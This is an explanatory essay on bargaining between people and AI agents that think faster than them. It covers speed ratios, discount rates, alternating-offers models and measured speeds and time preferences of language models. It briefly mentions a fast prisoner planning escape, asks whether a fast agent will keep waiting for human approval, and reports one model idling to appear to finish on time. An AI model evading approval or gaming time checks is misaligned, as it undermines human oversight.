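# Bargaining between humans and AI systems that run at different speeds

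## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how parties divide what they gain by agreeing. It usually assumes that time passes at the same rate for both parties. This may not hold for an AI system, which can do far more reasoning in an hour than the person it deals with. Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a firm and runs 1,000 times faster than the manager who supervises it. If the agent asks the manager to approve a contract on Monday morning and the manager answers on Tuesday morning, one day has passed for the manager. The agent, if it kept running, has had 1,000 days to think, or about 2.7 years.

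Does the difference in speed help or hurt the agent when it bargains with a human? And will the agent keep asking for permission if every answer takes years of the agent's time?

One common reaction is that waiting must be very hard on the agent, so its speed makes it impatient and weakens its bargaining position. A person who had to wait 2.7 years for a signature would give up a lot to have it sooner. If the agent resembles that person, it will accept worse terms to get an answer quickly, or look for a way to do without the answer.

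The opposite reaction is that the agent will win because its speed lets it prepare better. It can use the 2.7 years to read every contract the firm has ever signed, work out a reply to each objection the manager might raise, and rehearse the conversation many times before Tuesday. In *Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early version of this idea, in which a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly has years to plan an escape.

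An agent could be both in a hurry and well prepared, so the two reactions conflict only over the result. To settle that, we need to know how much the agent really loses from a day of delay and how such a loss affects the terms it gets. Answering both questions requires some vocabulary.

### Two clocks

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it, and it is the same for both parties. Subjective time is time counted in a party's own thinking. The speed ratio, k, is the AI's subjective time divided by the human's over the same wall-clock interval. In the opening case k is 1,000, so a one-minute pause by the manager lasts nearly 17 hours for the agent, and an hour's meeting lasts six weeks. The agent fits an eight-hour working day into 29 seconds of wall-clock time.

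The word "subjective" suggests that someone experiences the time passing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, considered such a case. They supposed that an upload, meaning a human brain simulated on a computer, could be sentient. If the upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a camera, the world will seem to it to move a thousand times slower. Tomasik (2011), in *Sentience and clock speed*, quoted the passage to start a discussion of what clock speed means for a mind's moral importance. The bargaining arithmetic doesn't depend on whether an agent has experiences or how much they matter morally, because we can measure its subjective time by how much reasoning it does.

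### What delay costs

The surplus is the total amount the parties gain by agreeing. If a human buyer would pay up to $1,000 for a machine part, and an AI agent selling for the manufacturer would take anything above $600, the surplus is $400. Any price between $600 and $1,000 leaves both sides better off, and they bargain over where in that range the price falls.

Delay matters because a gain that comes later is worth less today. The discount rate, r, is the rate per unit of wall-clock time at which a party's value for a delayed payoff falls. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of the value left after a given delay, and after a delay t it equals e^(-rt). For a party with a discount rate of 10% a year, δ for a one-year delay is about 0.905, so $1,000 due in a year is worth about $905 today. If the money is due tomorrow, δ is about 0.9997 and the $1,000 is worth $999.73, so a day's delay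 costs 27 cents. But if the party is an AI agent for which 2.7 years of its own time pass during that day, and the 10% rate applies to its own time, the $1,000 is worth only about $760. Whether an AI's impatience follows its own clock in this way is disputed.

Patience here means only a low discount rate over wall-clock time. Even an agitated party can be patient in this sense, if it values a later agreement almost as much as an immediate one.

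The discount rate also determines when waiting is worthwhile. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, showed that work on delayed rewards in biology, psychology, economics and machine learning comes down to a single rule: wait while the reward's growth rate is above the discount rate, and collect when the two are equal. In one of their examples, the reward grows by the same amount every period, so its growth rate falls from about 10% per period after 10 periods to about 5% after 20. A party with a discount rate of 5% per period should therefore collect after 20 periods. A party with a rate of 10% should collect after 10, when the reward is half as large.

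Tannira and Bettencourt traced discounting to three broad origins. A party may simply be impatient, which economists and psychologists often assume and seldom explain. It may risk never collecting the reward, because it could die or break down, or because the reward could spoil. Or it may measure the reward against a changing standard, as people do when they adjust for inflation. The risk of death alone would give people and animals discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than the ones researchers observe, so other causes must contribute. Artificial agents often discount because their engineers built them to. Engineers who train an agent by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding it for what it does, usually include a discount factor, mostly for convenience in computation.

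Another complication is that AI agents mostly bargain for somebody else. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of large language models that negotiate in supply chains, distinguishes economic patience from strategic patience. Economic patience is how much the person or firm the agent represents really loses from delay. Strategic patience is the discount factor the agent is told to use, which the researchers set in the prompt in these experiments. Classical models use a single discount factor, δ, for both, because they treat a round of bargaining and a period of real time as the same thing. Two fast agents can exchange twenty offers in a minute. The firm behind either agent loses almost nothing in that time, but an agent told to discount each round by 5% would value the deal at little more than a third of its starting value.

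### Taking turns to make offers

We need a model of the bargaining to work out a price from what each party loses by waiting. The usual model is alternating-offers bargaining, which goes back to Ingolf Ståhl in 1977 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) gives a short account. One party proposes a division of the surplus, and the other accepts or rejects it. Acceptance ends the game. After a rejection, some time passes, each party's payoff shrinks by its own discount factor, and the party that rejected the offer makes the next one. This can go on forever, and parties that never agree get nothing.

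Either party can insist on a minimum share, so almost any split of the surplus can result from a Nash equilibrium, in which each party responds as well as it can to the other's strategy. Suppose the seller in the example above announces that it will never take less than $240 of the $400 surplus. A buyer who believes this does best to offer $240, and a seller who gets $240 has no reason to change its policy. The same reasoning would support a demand for $100 or $390.

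Most of these outcomes depend on a threat that is never tested, and they are ruled out if we require that the seller would carry it out. Suppose the seller's discount factor for one round is 0.9. If it refuses today and gets its $240 in the next round, that is worth $216 to it now. So if the buyer offers $220, the seller should accept, whatever it announced beforehand.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing its own strategy at any point the game might reach, including points it never reaches if both play as planned. This rules out bluffs like the seller's. Ray shows that with two parties and a given first proposer, only one division is possible in such an equilibrium. That division depends on the two discount factors and on who proposes first, and a party gets more the less it loses by waiting.

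The model therefore makes the impatience argument precise. If speed raises an agent's discount rate over wall-clock time, the agent should do worse, and one can calculate by how much. The model is less useful for the preparation argument. In the basic model, each party knows the other's discount factor and reasons without error from the first move, so another 2.7 years of thinking would add nothing. Because real managers do overlook things, the model will understate whatever an agent gains by preparing.

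### Where the question comes from

The economics of fast minds owes most to the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) observed that to a fast upload, computers would seem slower, the Earth bigger and interest rates lower, so for a given set of values, investing in the future would attract the upload less. An account that pays 5% a year pays an upload with a speed ratio of 1,000 only 0.005% per year of its own time. This is the original form of the impatience argument, but Hanson attached a condition to it. If fast uploads could also make wealth grow faster, in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise to match, and slower people would find saving much more tempting. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) took 1,000 as the typical speed ratio of an emulated mind.

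In an essay for the forum LessWrong around 2010, Jacob Cannell imagined a mind a million times faster than ours that would experience a year every thirty seconds. He argued that a civilisation of such minds would have to wait so long for anything far away that it would turn inward rather than expand to other stars.

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Andrew Critch, who writes on the risks of AI, described showing people a slow-motion film in which bystanders barely move while a train comes to a stop. He then asked them to imagine AI systems that make decisions 10 million times faster than humans, and to which we would look about as lively as plants. He had tried the argument on roughly 30 people, half of them with the film, and thought that those who saw it spent considerably longer coming up with ideas of their own. This was his impression from conversations, and it concerns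 how persuasive the comparison is. Several readers objected that an AI that has to act through machines or people can go no faster than they do. The objection is fair and applies exactly to the purchasing agent, which has to wait until Tuesday for an answer due on Tuesday, however quickly it thinks.

None of these authors wrote down a bargaining model. The closest formal precedent comes from theoretical computer science. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) studied games in which a player's payoff shrinks with the computing time the player uses. In one game, Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Standard game theory predicts that Bob always wins, since it lets him compute for as long as he likes without reducing his payoff. In practice, one would expect Alice to win by naming a number too large to factor in any reasonable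 time. Fortnow and Santhanam wanted to explain this mismatch, which disappears when computing time reduces the payoff.

They also considered two players who are equally patient by the wall clock, each losing half the payoff with every second that passes. One has a computer that performs a million operations a second, and the other's performs a trillion. The discount rate per operation is then about 10^-6 for the slow player and 10^-12 for the fast one, so they called the player with the faster machine "effectively more patient". In Hanson's account, fast minds find the future less attractive. The accounts differ because Hanson assumes an upload keeps its old impatience per year of its own time, while they assume both players are equally impatient per second of wall-clock time.

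Even this model does not describe bargaining, because each player moves only once. It also lowers a player's payoff only for that player's own computing, on the ground that a player who has finished can spend the time on something else. It therefore leaves out the loss from waiting for the other side to move, which is the loss that matters in a negotiation.

Bargaining theory and the writing on fast minds developed separately, and parts of the analysis apply established theory to a case its founders did not have in mind. The analysis begins by measuring the speed ratio and deciding which clock the AI's impatience follows, because calculating how the gains are divided requires a discount rate for each side. It then corrects that division for what the simple model omits, such as deadlines and outside offers, and compares the result with bargaining experiments. It ends with agreements that have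 to hold for years and with the manager's problem, which is whether a fast agent will wait for approval and how to design the approval process so that it does.

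## Measuring how much faster the AI runs

The opening case assumed a speed ratio of 1,000. For a real system, someone has to measure the ratio, and the result depends on what they measure. For example, a model may write 18 times faster than a person types and still take ten minutes to reply to an offer.

Chip speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks. A graphics processor runs through about a billion cycles a second, while a synapse in the brain typically fires between 1 and 100 times. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum essay, explains why this doesn't mean AI thinks millions of times faster. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it can't start one token until it has finished the last. For each token, the chip must carry out perhaps 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence, each taking about 100 microseconds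 if the chip is to work efficiently. That makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any one conversation. Similarly, a thousand copies of an agent can read a thousand contracts at once, but they can't speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

### How fast it writes and reasons

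The strongest models of autumn 2026 run close to the essay's figure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 tokens a second, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists that Anthropic model at 62. Customers can also buy a fast mode for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026) reports that a smaller coding model on specialised chips exceeds 1,000 tokens a second.

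To compare these speeds with a person's, we convert tokens into words. A comment on the forum essay estimated that 50 tokens is about 20 words and that a fast typist writes about one word a second. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) uses a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Adults read English silently at roughly 240 words a minute.

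| Comparison | Person, words per second | Model, words per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, against GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Speaking, against GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 18 | 7 |
| Reading, against GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Typing, against GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1 | 400 | 400 |

These numbers are rough. A more common rule of thumb, three-quarters of a word per token, would nearly double the estimate of the model's speed. People also think faster than they type, so the typing ratio probably exaggerates the gap in thinking. But for the strongest models, k measured this way is between about 5 and 35, and 18 is a good enough value for examples.

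### How long it takes over a whole task

OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding four terms: the number of tokens generated divided by the generation speed, the time to process the input, the time tools take to run, and network delays. Faster generation shortens only the first term, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Fable 5.1 got the same score on its main index, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. At the speeds above, generating those tokens takes Astra 10 minutes and Fable 21, although Fable generates tokens faster.

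The user's settings affect the time per task as much as the choice of model does. In a revised version of the index, Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest reasoning effort and 9.4 minutes one step lower, though its output speed is almost the same at both settings. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists the shortest time as 0.6 minutes, for GPT-6 Luna on low effort.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) timed three models on 222 tasks ranging from exam questions to research projects, with no time limit. The median time was 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Tasks that involve operating ordinary software take longer. On one set of such tasks, OpenAI reported about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for Sol.

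Suppose a supplier sends a 6,000-word draft contract and wants a 500-word reply. A person needs 25 minutes to read the draft and about 8 to type the reply. If they think for another 27 minutes, the job takes an hour. An agent that uses 27,000 tokens at Astra's speed needs 10 minutes, so it is 6 times faster. A light model that finishes in 0.6 minutes is 100 times faster, though its reply may be worse. Both figures differ from the 18-fold speedup based on typing speed, because the agent and the person don't use the same number of words to produce a reply.

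Models' own estimates of this ratio are not reliable. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times. But in the main study, Sol's forecasts of its own working time were about three times too long. If its preliminary estimate was off by the same factor for itself but accurate for the professional, the true ratio was closer to nine.

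### How fast it answers and decides

Before an agent can answer an offer, it has to notice that one has arrived. *SentinelBench* (2026) measured how quickly agents react to an event they are watching for. Across three models and two methods of waiting, the median ranged from 23 to 124 seconds. For GPT-5.4, the most recent of the three, it was 42 seconds with one method and 52 with the other. A model on a low setting can then begin its answer within a few seconds. Artificial Analysis measured 2.46 seconds for Astra. More reasoning takes longer. In the negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues ran, GPT-5 generated about 1,800 reasoning tokens per message, and Astra would take 40 seconds to generate that many.

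The answer then has to reach the person. Messages from the main model in those negotiations averaged about 90 words, which take about 36 seconds to say aloud. A faster model can't shorten that time, because the listener wouldn't keep up with faster speech.

The last quantity is the number of decisions per hour. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for Astra, 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. In each turn, the model acts and sees the result. If those tasks took the median times reported in *AgentTime*, Astra would take about 140 turns an hour, Sol about 450 and Fable 5.1 about 280. The two sets of tasks differ, so these rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Most turns are also trivial, such as opening a file.

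Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that the rate of good decisions matters more than the speed of thought. He imagined a society that thinks 100 times faster than ours but where each person makes only one decision a century. An outside observer would see very little happen. Barnett also pointed out that speed trades off against quality. He guessed that people would keep choosing better models over faster ones for the most complex and important work, and that those models would end up running within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed.

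The 2026 figures mostly support him. Astra takes twice as long per task at its highest effort setting as at the next one down, and its index score rises from 55 to 57. OpenAI offers the slower setting because some users want those 2 points. More thinking time doesn't guarantee better decisions. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work and compared their scores at the shortest and longest times requested for each task. The longest was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose for about a quarter. This weakens the preparation argument, because an agent with years of its own time before Tuesday's meeting may run out of useful things to do in the first few hours. Some users also want speed, as the fast mode of Opus 5 shows, but its speedup of 2.5 times is small compared with those people imagine for future minds.

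### Hanson's factor of 1,000

In the best-known large estimate, Hanson puts a typical emulated mind, or em, at 1,000 times human speed. Nobody can build an em yet, so the figure is part of a hypothetical scenario, and Hanson bases it on economic reasoning.

The brain has many slow parts that work at once. If an em's hardware copies this design, engineers can make the em faster by spreading the work over more processors. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) compares the costs of two ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but the same memory. As long as computing power is the main expense, an hour of Anna's thinking costs about the same as an hour of Ben's, and she finishes it in half the time. Hanson expects cost to stay proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed.

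*Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, derives the million-fold speedup from hardware. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits switch about 10 billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 circuit cycles to imitate one firing of a neuron, the em would run a million times faster than a brain. Energy and cooling requirements could lower that limit.

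Hardware therefore permits speeds far above 1,000 times human speed, and demand determines how fast ems run. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson connected the 1,000 figure to a forecast that the em economy would double every month. At that speed, an em lives through about 83 years in a month, after which its mind has become too inflexible to compete and it retires. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that ems gain more from speed when their negotiations are more important, because they can out-think the other side. He added that ems that often talk to one another would cluster at common speeds, and those that often talk to humans would run at close to human speed.

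So even in Hanson's scenario, 1,000 times human speed applies to an em that deals mostly with other ems. For an AI that bargains with people, that figure is better used as a high value for testing a calculation. Current language models also lack the feature that makes speed cheap for ems, because they have to produce tokens one after another.

### Work that does not speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

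Suppose a purchase takes ten hours of work. An agent can do nine of those hours, which are spent reading, comparing and drafting. In the tenth, the supplier's sales representative and the firm's manager read documents and reply. An agent 18 times faster than a person does its nine hours of work in 30 minutes, so the purchase takes an hour and a half, which is 6.7 times faster. An agent 1,000 times faster does the same work in 32 seconds, which makes the purchase 9.9 times faster. No agent can make the purchase more than 10 times faster, because the people still need their hour. If the purchase also waits 24 hours for a signature, it takes 34 hours without an agent, 25.5 with the slower agent and just over 25 with the faster one.

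*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, applies Amdahl's law to a chamber from a Japanese cartoon. The chamber's door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so people in it live 365 times faster than the world outside. Gwern found surprisingly few good uses for it. A researcher whose laptop fails inside has to wait a year for a replacement. A team of programmers could come out after a day with a year's worth of improvements to a phone's software, but the company would still have to review them, test them in the real world and send them to customers.

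A mind on a computer escapes most of the chamber's drawbacks, so Gwern did not conclude that speed is useless. Such a mind can exchange messages with the world at any time, although a web page that loads in one second would take over six minutes of its own time. When it has to wait, it can switch to another task or slow itself down. Ageing doesn't limit it either. But the people it works with remain as slow as before, and as the software improves, they come to account for nearly all of the time a job takes. Gwern expected this to create commercial pressure to remove people from the work.

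### Whether a model can tell how long things take

To judge how much a delay will hurt it, a party must know how long the delay will last. Language models have trouble with this because the text they process contains no information about how fast they are running. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), four models estimated how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was six times too long. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding task was quicker, GPT-5 identified the slower task only twice, so it was apparently judging time by how difficult a task sounded.

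Models also struggle to notice time that passes between messages. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which the user's last question comes after a short or long gap and concerns something the agent has already looked up, such as a share price. Human judges decided whether the agent should check again. Even with timestamps on every message, none of the 18 models tested scored above 65% for agreement with the judges, where guessing would score 50%. Training small models further on the judges' choices greatly increased their agreement.

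Sehgal and colleagues tested the problem in bargaining. Two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer with a deadline of four to six minutes. Only 4% of the negotiations ended in a deal when the copies were told the deadline just at the start, compared with 32% when every message showed the time left. The same model could compromise, since it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was on turns instead of minutes. Repeated reminders to act with urgency, without numbers, worked better than the countdown. Instructions to keep track of the time slightly hurt a smaller model but, in a later batch of runs, helped GPT-5.1 more than the countdown did.

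Newer models do better when they can consult a clock. *AgentTime* tested three that could do so and were told how long to work. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Some of Astra's accuracy came from idling, because in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. The models were worse at forecasting how long they would take on tasks without a time limit. Before starting, they misjudged the time by typical factors of 2.6 to 3.8, and most of the errors were overestimates.

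Such errors change the terms an agent will accept. Suppose an agent is selling fresh fish that loses $1 of value a minute. The agent needs 10 minutes to prepare a counteroffer but expects to need 29, an error of the size typical for Astra. It therefore overestimates the cost of refusing the current offer by $19 and will accept a price up to $19 too low. An agent that loses track of a deadline makes the opposite mistake of holding out for a better price until time runs out, and both sides lose the whole surplus.

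### What to write down

Each case requires six numbers. All except k are in wall-clock time. They should come from logs of past negotiations where these exist, since the agent's own forecasts may be wrong by a factor of three. The values below are for the supplier's contract, with an agent like Astra and a manager who takes a day to approve.

| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed ratio, k | 18 |
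| AI's time to prepare an offer | 10 minutes |
| Human's time to prepare an offer | 60 minutes |
| AI's time to answer an offer | 1 minute |
| Human's time to answer an offer | 30 minutes |
| Approval latency, L | 24 hours |

The two answering times are shorter than the preparation times because they cover only a yes or no. If the firm leaves the agent running during a one-day wait for approval, the wait comes to 18 days of the agent's own time, far less than in the opening case.

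## Deciding which clock the AI's impatience follows

A one-day wait for approval may last 18 days, or 1,000, on an agent's own clock. The extra time makes the contract worth less to the agent only if its impatience follows that clock. If its impatience follows the wall clock, the wait counts as one day for the agent, as it does for the manager.

### Impatience on the AI's own clock

Suppose an agent discounts payoffs at 5% per year of its own time. At k = 1,000, it goes through 1,000 such years in one wall-clock year, so r_A is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 per wall-clock year. The discount factor for one day is e^(-50/365), or about 0.87, so the agent loses 13% of the payoff's value by waiting a day. The value halves in about five days, and $1,000 due in 30 days is worth $16 now. A person with the same 5% rate loses 14 cents on $1,000 by waiting a day, and the value takes almost 14 years to halve.

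The effect is much smaller at the speeds of current models. With k = 18, r_A is 0.9 per year, so a day's delay reduces the value by 0.25%, and the value halves in about nine months. The AI's rate is still 18 times the person's, which could matter because the division of the surplus depends on both rates.

The arithmetic assumes that the agent prefers sooner to later and measures delay in subjective time. An AI may also lose by waiting for reasons unrelated to how fast it thinks.

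### Adding up the sources of impatience

If the agent measures delay in subjective time, its preference for sooner over later adds k × s to r_A, where s is its discount rate per subjective year. If it measures delay by the wall clock, the preference adds only s.

An AI may also never collect the payoff, because someone shuts it down or replaces it, or because a competitor gets there first. Firms retire models on calendar schedules, so thinking faster doesn't bring retirement closer. Faster rivals can increase the risk of losing a deal, but that depends on their speed, not the agent's. The rate of such losses, h, is therefore mostly a wall-clock rate. But if a firm replaces its purchasing agent during the wait, the firm still gets the contract, so an agent that cares only about the firm's gain loses nothing by being replaced.

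The AI may give up other work while it waits. A faster agent could do more work per day, so this loss, w, grows with k if the agent has to sit idle. An agent that can read the next contract while the manager considers this one loses little or nothing.

Deadlines run on the wall clock, so if the supplier's quote expires on Friday, it expires then for everyone. A deadline with a known date needs separate treatment, because the payoff keeps its value until that date and then loses all of it. But if the supplier could withdraw the quote at any moment, the risk acts like an additional discount rate, d.

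Each source multiplies the payoff by its own discount factor, so the rates add:

r_A = k·s + h + w + d

To see how much speed contributes, suppose an agent stands to gain $10,000 and has a 5% rate of time preference. It is replaced once a year on average, and replacement would cost it the gain. The supplier withdraws an average of two quotes a year. While idle, the agent gives up work worth $1 per day of its own time. Dividing the value of the work lost in a year by the $10,000 converts this loss to a rate, which is a good approximation for short waits.

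| Source (rate per wall-clock year) | Own clock, idle, k = 18 | Own clock, idle, k = 1,000 | Wall clock, other work to do, any k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for sooner | 0.9 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Replacement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Work forgone | 0.66 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Withdrawn quote | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total, r_A | 4.56 | 89.5 | 3.05 |
| Cost of a one-day wait | 1.2% | 22% | 0.8% |

The last column is the same for every value of k. In this model, speed makes an agent impatient only if the agent measures its time preference on its own clock or has nothing else to do while it waits. Someone who predicts that a fast AI will be impatient has to show that at least one of these conditions holds.

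### Whether discounting follows thinking speed

One commenter on Cannell's essay about fast civilisations took him to assume that a machine that thinks as much in a day as we do in a century will care as little about tomorrow as we do about the next century. The commenter rejected that link and argued that a machine's discount rate depends more on its expected lifetime (how long it expects to go on receiving benefits itself) and its planning horizon (the point beyond which its forecasts are only guesses).

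Cannell replied that he hadn't meant to connect subjective time to the discount rate. He tended to agree that for most agents the rate and the horizon probably depend on expected lifetime, though he found it hard to show why they always should. He also said that his case against space travel didn't rest on slow returns, because a fast mind would find investments in better computers just as slow to pay off. His essay relied more on the work a fast civilisation would forgo at home by spending the same resources on travel. That argument can hold even if fast minds are perfectly patient.

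A simple mathematical version of the lifetime argument sets a party's discount rate at 1 divided by the number of years it expects to live. A person with 50 years left has a rate of 2%. A machine that expects to last 50 wall-clock years at k = 1,000 has 50,000 subjective years left, so its rate per subjective year is 0.002%. Multiplying by k gives 2% per wall-clock year, the same as the person's, because the speed ratio cancels out. Another of Cannell's readers made the same point informally, suggesting that living a million times longer would offset the impatience of thinking a million times faster.

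The cancellation fails if the machine's life has a fixed length in subjective time. Hanson's typical em, for example, retires after about 83 years of its own time, or one month at k = 1,000. Under this rule, its discount rate is 1/83 per subjective year, or 12 per wall-clock year, so a one-day wait reduces a payoff's value to it by about 3%. To apply the lifetime argument, we therefore need to know what will end the machine's life, since a company's schedule for retiring models runs on wall-clock time but wear from use builds up in subjective time.

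The planning horizon is harder to assign to either clock. A faster machine might forecast further ahead because it can work through more possibilities, which would make it more patient. But if many fast machines are active at once, the world may change so quickly that everyone's forecasts, including humans', fail sooner.

The choice of clock also affects how much a mind gains by running faster. This issue came up in *Do you know how many lives lost to measles one corpsicle costs?*, a forum discussion that compared preserving a few people for an extremely long life with saving thousands from measles. One participant proposed a discount rate of 1% a year. Another asked whether that meant "sidereal or subjective time" (sidereal here means wall-clock) and observed that under a wall-clock rate, faster hardware would avoid most of the losses from discounting. At 1% a year, an endless life at human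 speed is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years. With k = 1,000 and a wall-clock rate, it is worth 100,000 subjective years, because the mind lives 1,000 subjective years for each year of discounting. With a subjective rate, it is worth 100 subjective years at any speed. Fortnow and Santhanam's "effectively more patient" player benefits from a wall-clock rate in the same way.

Several of Cannell's readers made the more basic objection that the premise is anthropomorphic. Humans dislike waiting, but an AI whose goals require it to deal with a slow world can simply wait. One reader said that a fast mind bored by a bullet's flight across a room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Another argued that only the eventual gain in utility matters, not how long the process takes from the AI's perspective.

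The objection has little force against Hanson's original claim, since an upload would presumably keep the human dislike of waiting, at least at first. An AI built another way would not inherit that dislike in the same way, so anyone who expects it to be impatient must identify a cause. Training might be one, because the discount factor in reinforcement learning usually applies per step, and a faster agent takes more steps per hour. At 140 steps an hour, roughly Astra's rate, a discount of 0.1% per step would make a reward an hour away worth 13% less. A trained model may not value outcomes this way, however, because the discount factor is part of the training procedure and need not become one of the model's own preferences. Language models may also have picked up human attitudes to delay from the human writing they learn from.

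### What happens when an agent pauses

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent keeps running while it waits, but most language models don't. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's active state, when it processes input and writes a reply, from its standby state, when it waits for input and computes nothing. No subjective time passes in standby. If an agent sends its request on Monday and runs again only when the answer arrives on Tuesday, it doesn't go through the 1,000 subjective days of waiting in the opening case.

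Many arrangements fall between constant running and a complete pause. If the agent runs for a fraction f of the wait, its time preference contributes f·k·s to r_A instead of k·s. Suppose the agent wakes once an hour and spends ten seconds checking for the manager's answer. It then runs for four minutes a day, or 2.8 days of its own time at k = 1,000. With a 5% subjective rate, a day's wait reduces the payoff's value by 0.04% instead of 13%.

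Pausing also saves the firm money on computing. In the monitoring tests of *SentinelBench*, agents that paused with a dedicated waiting tool cost much less to run than agents that repeatedly slept and checked. A firm that only wants to know when the manager has replied therefore has little reason to keep the agent running all night.

How an agent waits would matter even more if it discounted by the step. At a discount of 0.1% per step, an agent that checks once a minute takes 1,440 steps in a day, and the payoff loses 76% of its value. If the agent instead makes one call to a waiting tool that returns a day later, it takes one step and the payoff loses 0.1%. Neither figure depends on how fast the agent thinks between steps.

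A paused agent can't tell on its own how long it has paused. Wang and colleagues calculate wall-clock time by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds each one takes. This works for a model's own output because its writing speed is fairly steady. At 45 tokens a second, 2,700 tokens take one minute. The formula fails for the other side's messages, because a manager may think for a day before typing "approved" or paste in ten pages within a second.

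The agent must therefore learn about the delay from a timestamp or a clock, and it has to give that information enough weight. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of chatbot replies and asked which had taken longer to generate. In the hardest version, the timestamps showed that the shorter reply had taken longer, and the prompt also included each reply's token count. The four models without extended reasoning were right only 13% to 49% of the time, because they often judged by length. The two reasoning models scored 94% and 99%.

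During the pause, the supplier may sell the stock to someone else, or the quote may expire overnight. Pausing reduces the own-clock part of r_A to zero but leaves h and d unchanged. It can also cause a new loss if the agent resumes and acts on outdated information. *ChronoState* (2026) addresses this by giving a model the elapsed time through a hidden channel, outside the visible prompt, so that the model can decide whether its information from before the pause is still usable.

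If an agent measures delay only in subjective time, its time preference gives it no reason to prefer a pause of a second to a pause of a century. A fast agent of this kind could avoid the subjective delay by switching itself off until the answer comes, provided that someone reliable will wake it. The 13% loss in the strong case therefore applies only to an agent that can't pause or chooses not to, perhaps because it wants to keep watch or prepare for the next round.

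### The time preferences researchers have measured

Several groups have asked language models the standard question from human experiments, whether to take a smaller sum now or a larger one later. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The prompt asked each model to choose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers, for example, ran from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted each model's choices.

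The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9% for GPT-5, 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On a consistency scale where 1 means that every choice fits a single rate, 15 of the 16 models scored at least 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. When the prompt specified the user's interest rate, the 15 models tested this way applied it correctly at least 94% of the time. Fish and colleagues also gave the user 36 names in tests of six models. The names had no significant effect, and the choice of model accounted for 98% of the variation in the rates.

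These are ordinary wall-clock interest rates. None of the models behaved as if it applied such a rate to its own time. At a 5% rate, a model with k = 18 that did so would require about $246 in a year in place of $100 now, and it would have refused every one-year offer in the test.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used much smaller sums, in choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each of 12 models received a list of eight questions and gave the first one at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted the answers into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95. This narrow range makes the results hard to compare with those from *EconEvals*. A party indifferent between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks has a discount factor of 0.95 over that time, or a rate of about 67%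 a year. If 0.95 is the most patient answer the scale allows, the test can't distinguish a model with a 5% rate from one with a 60% rate.

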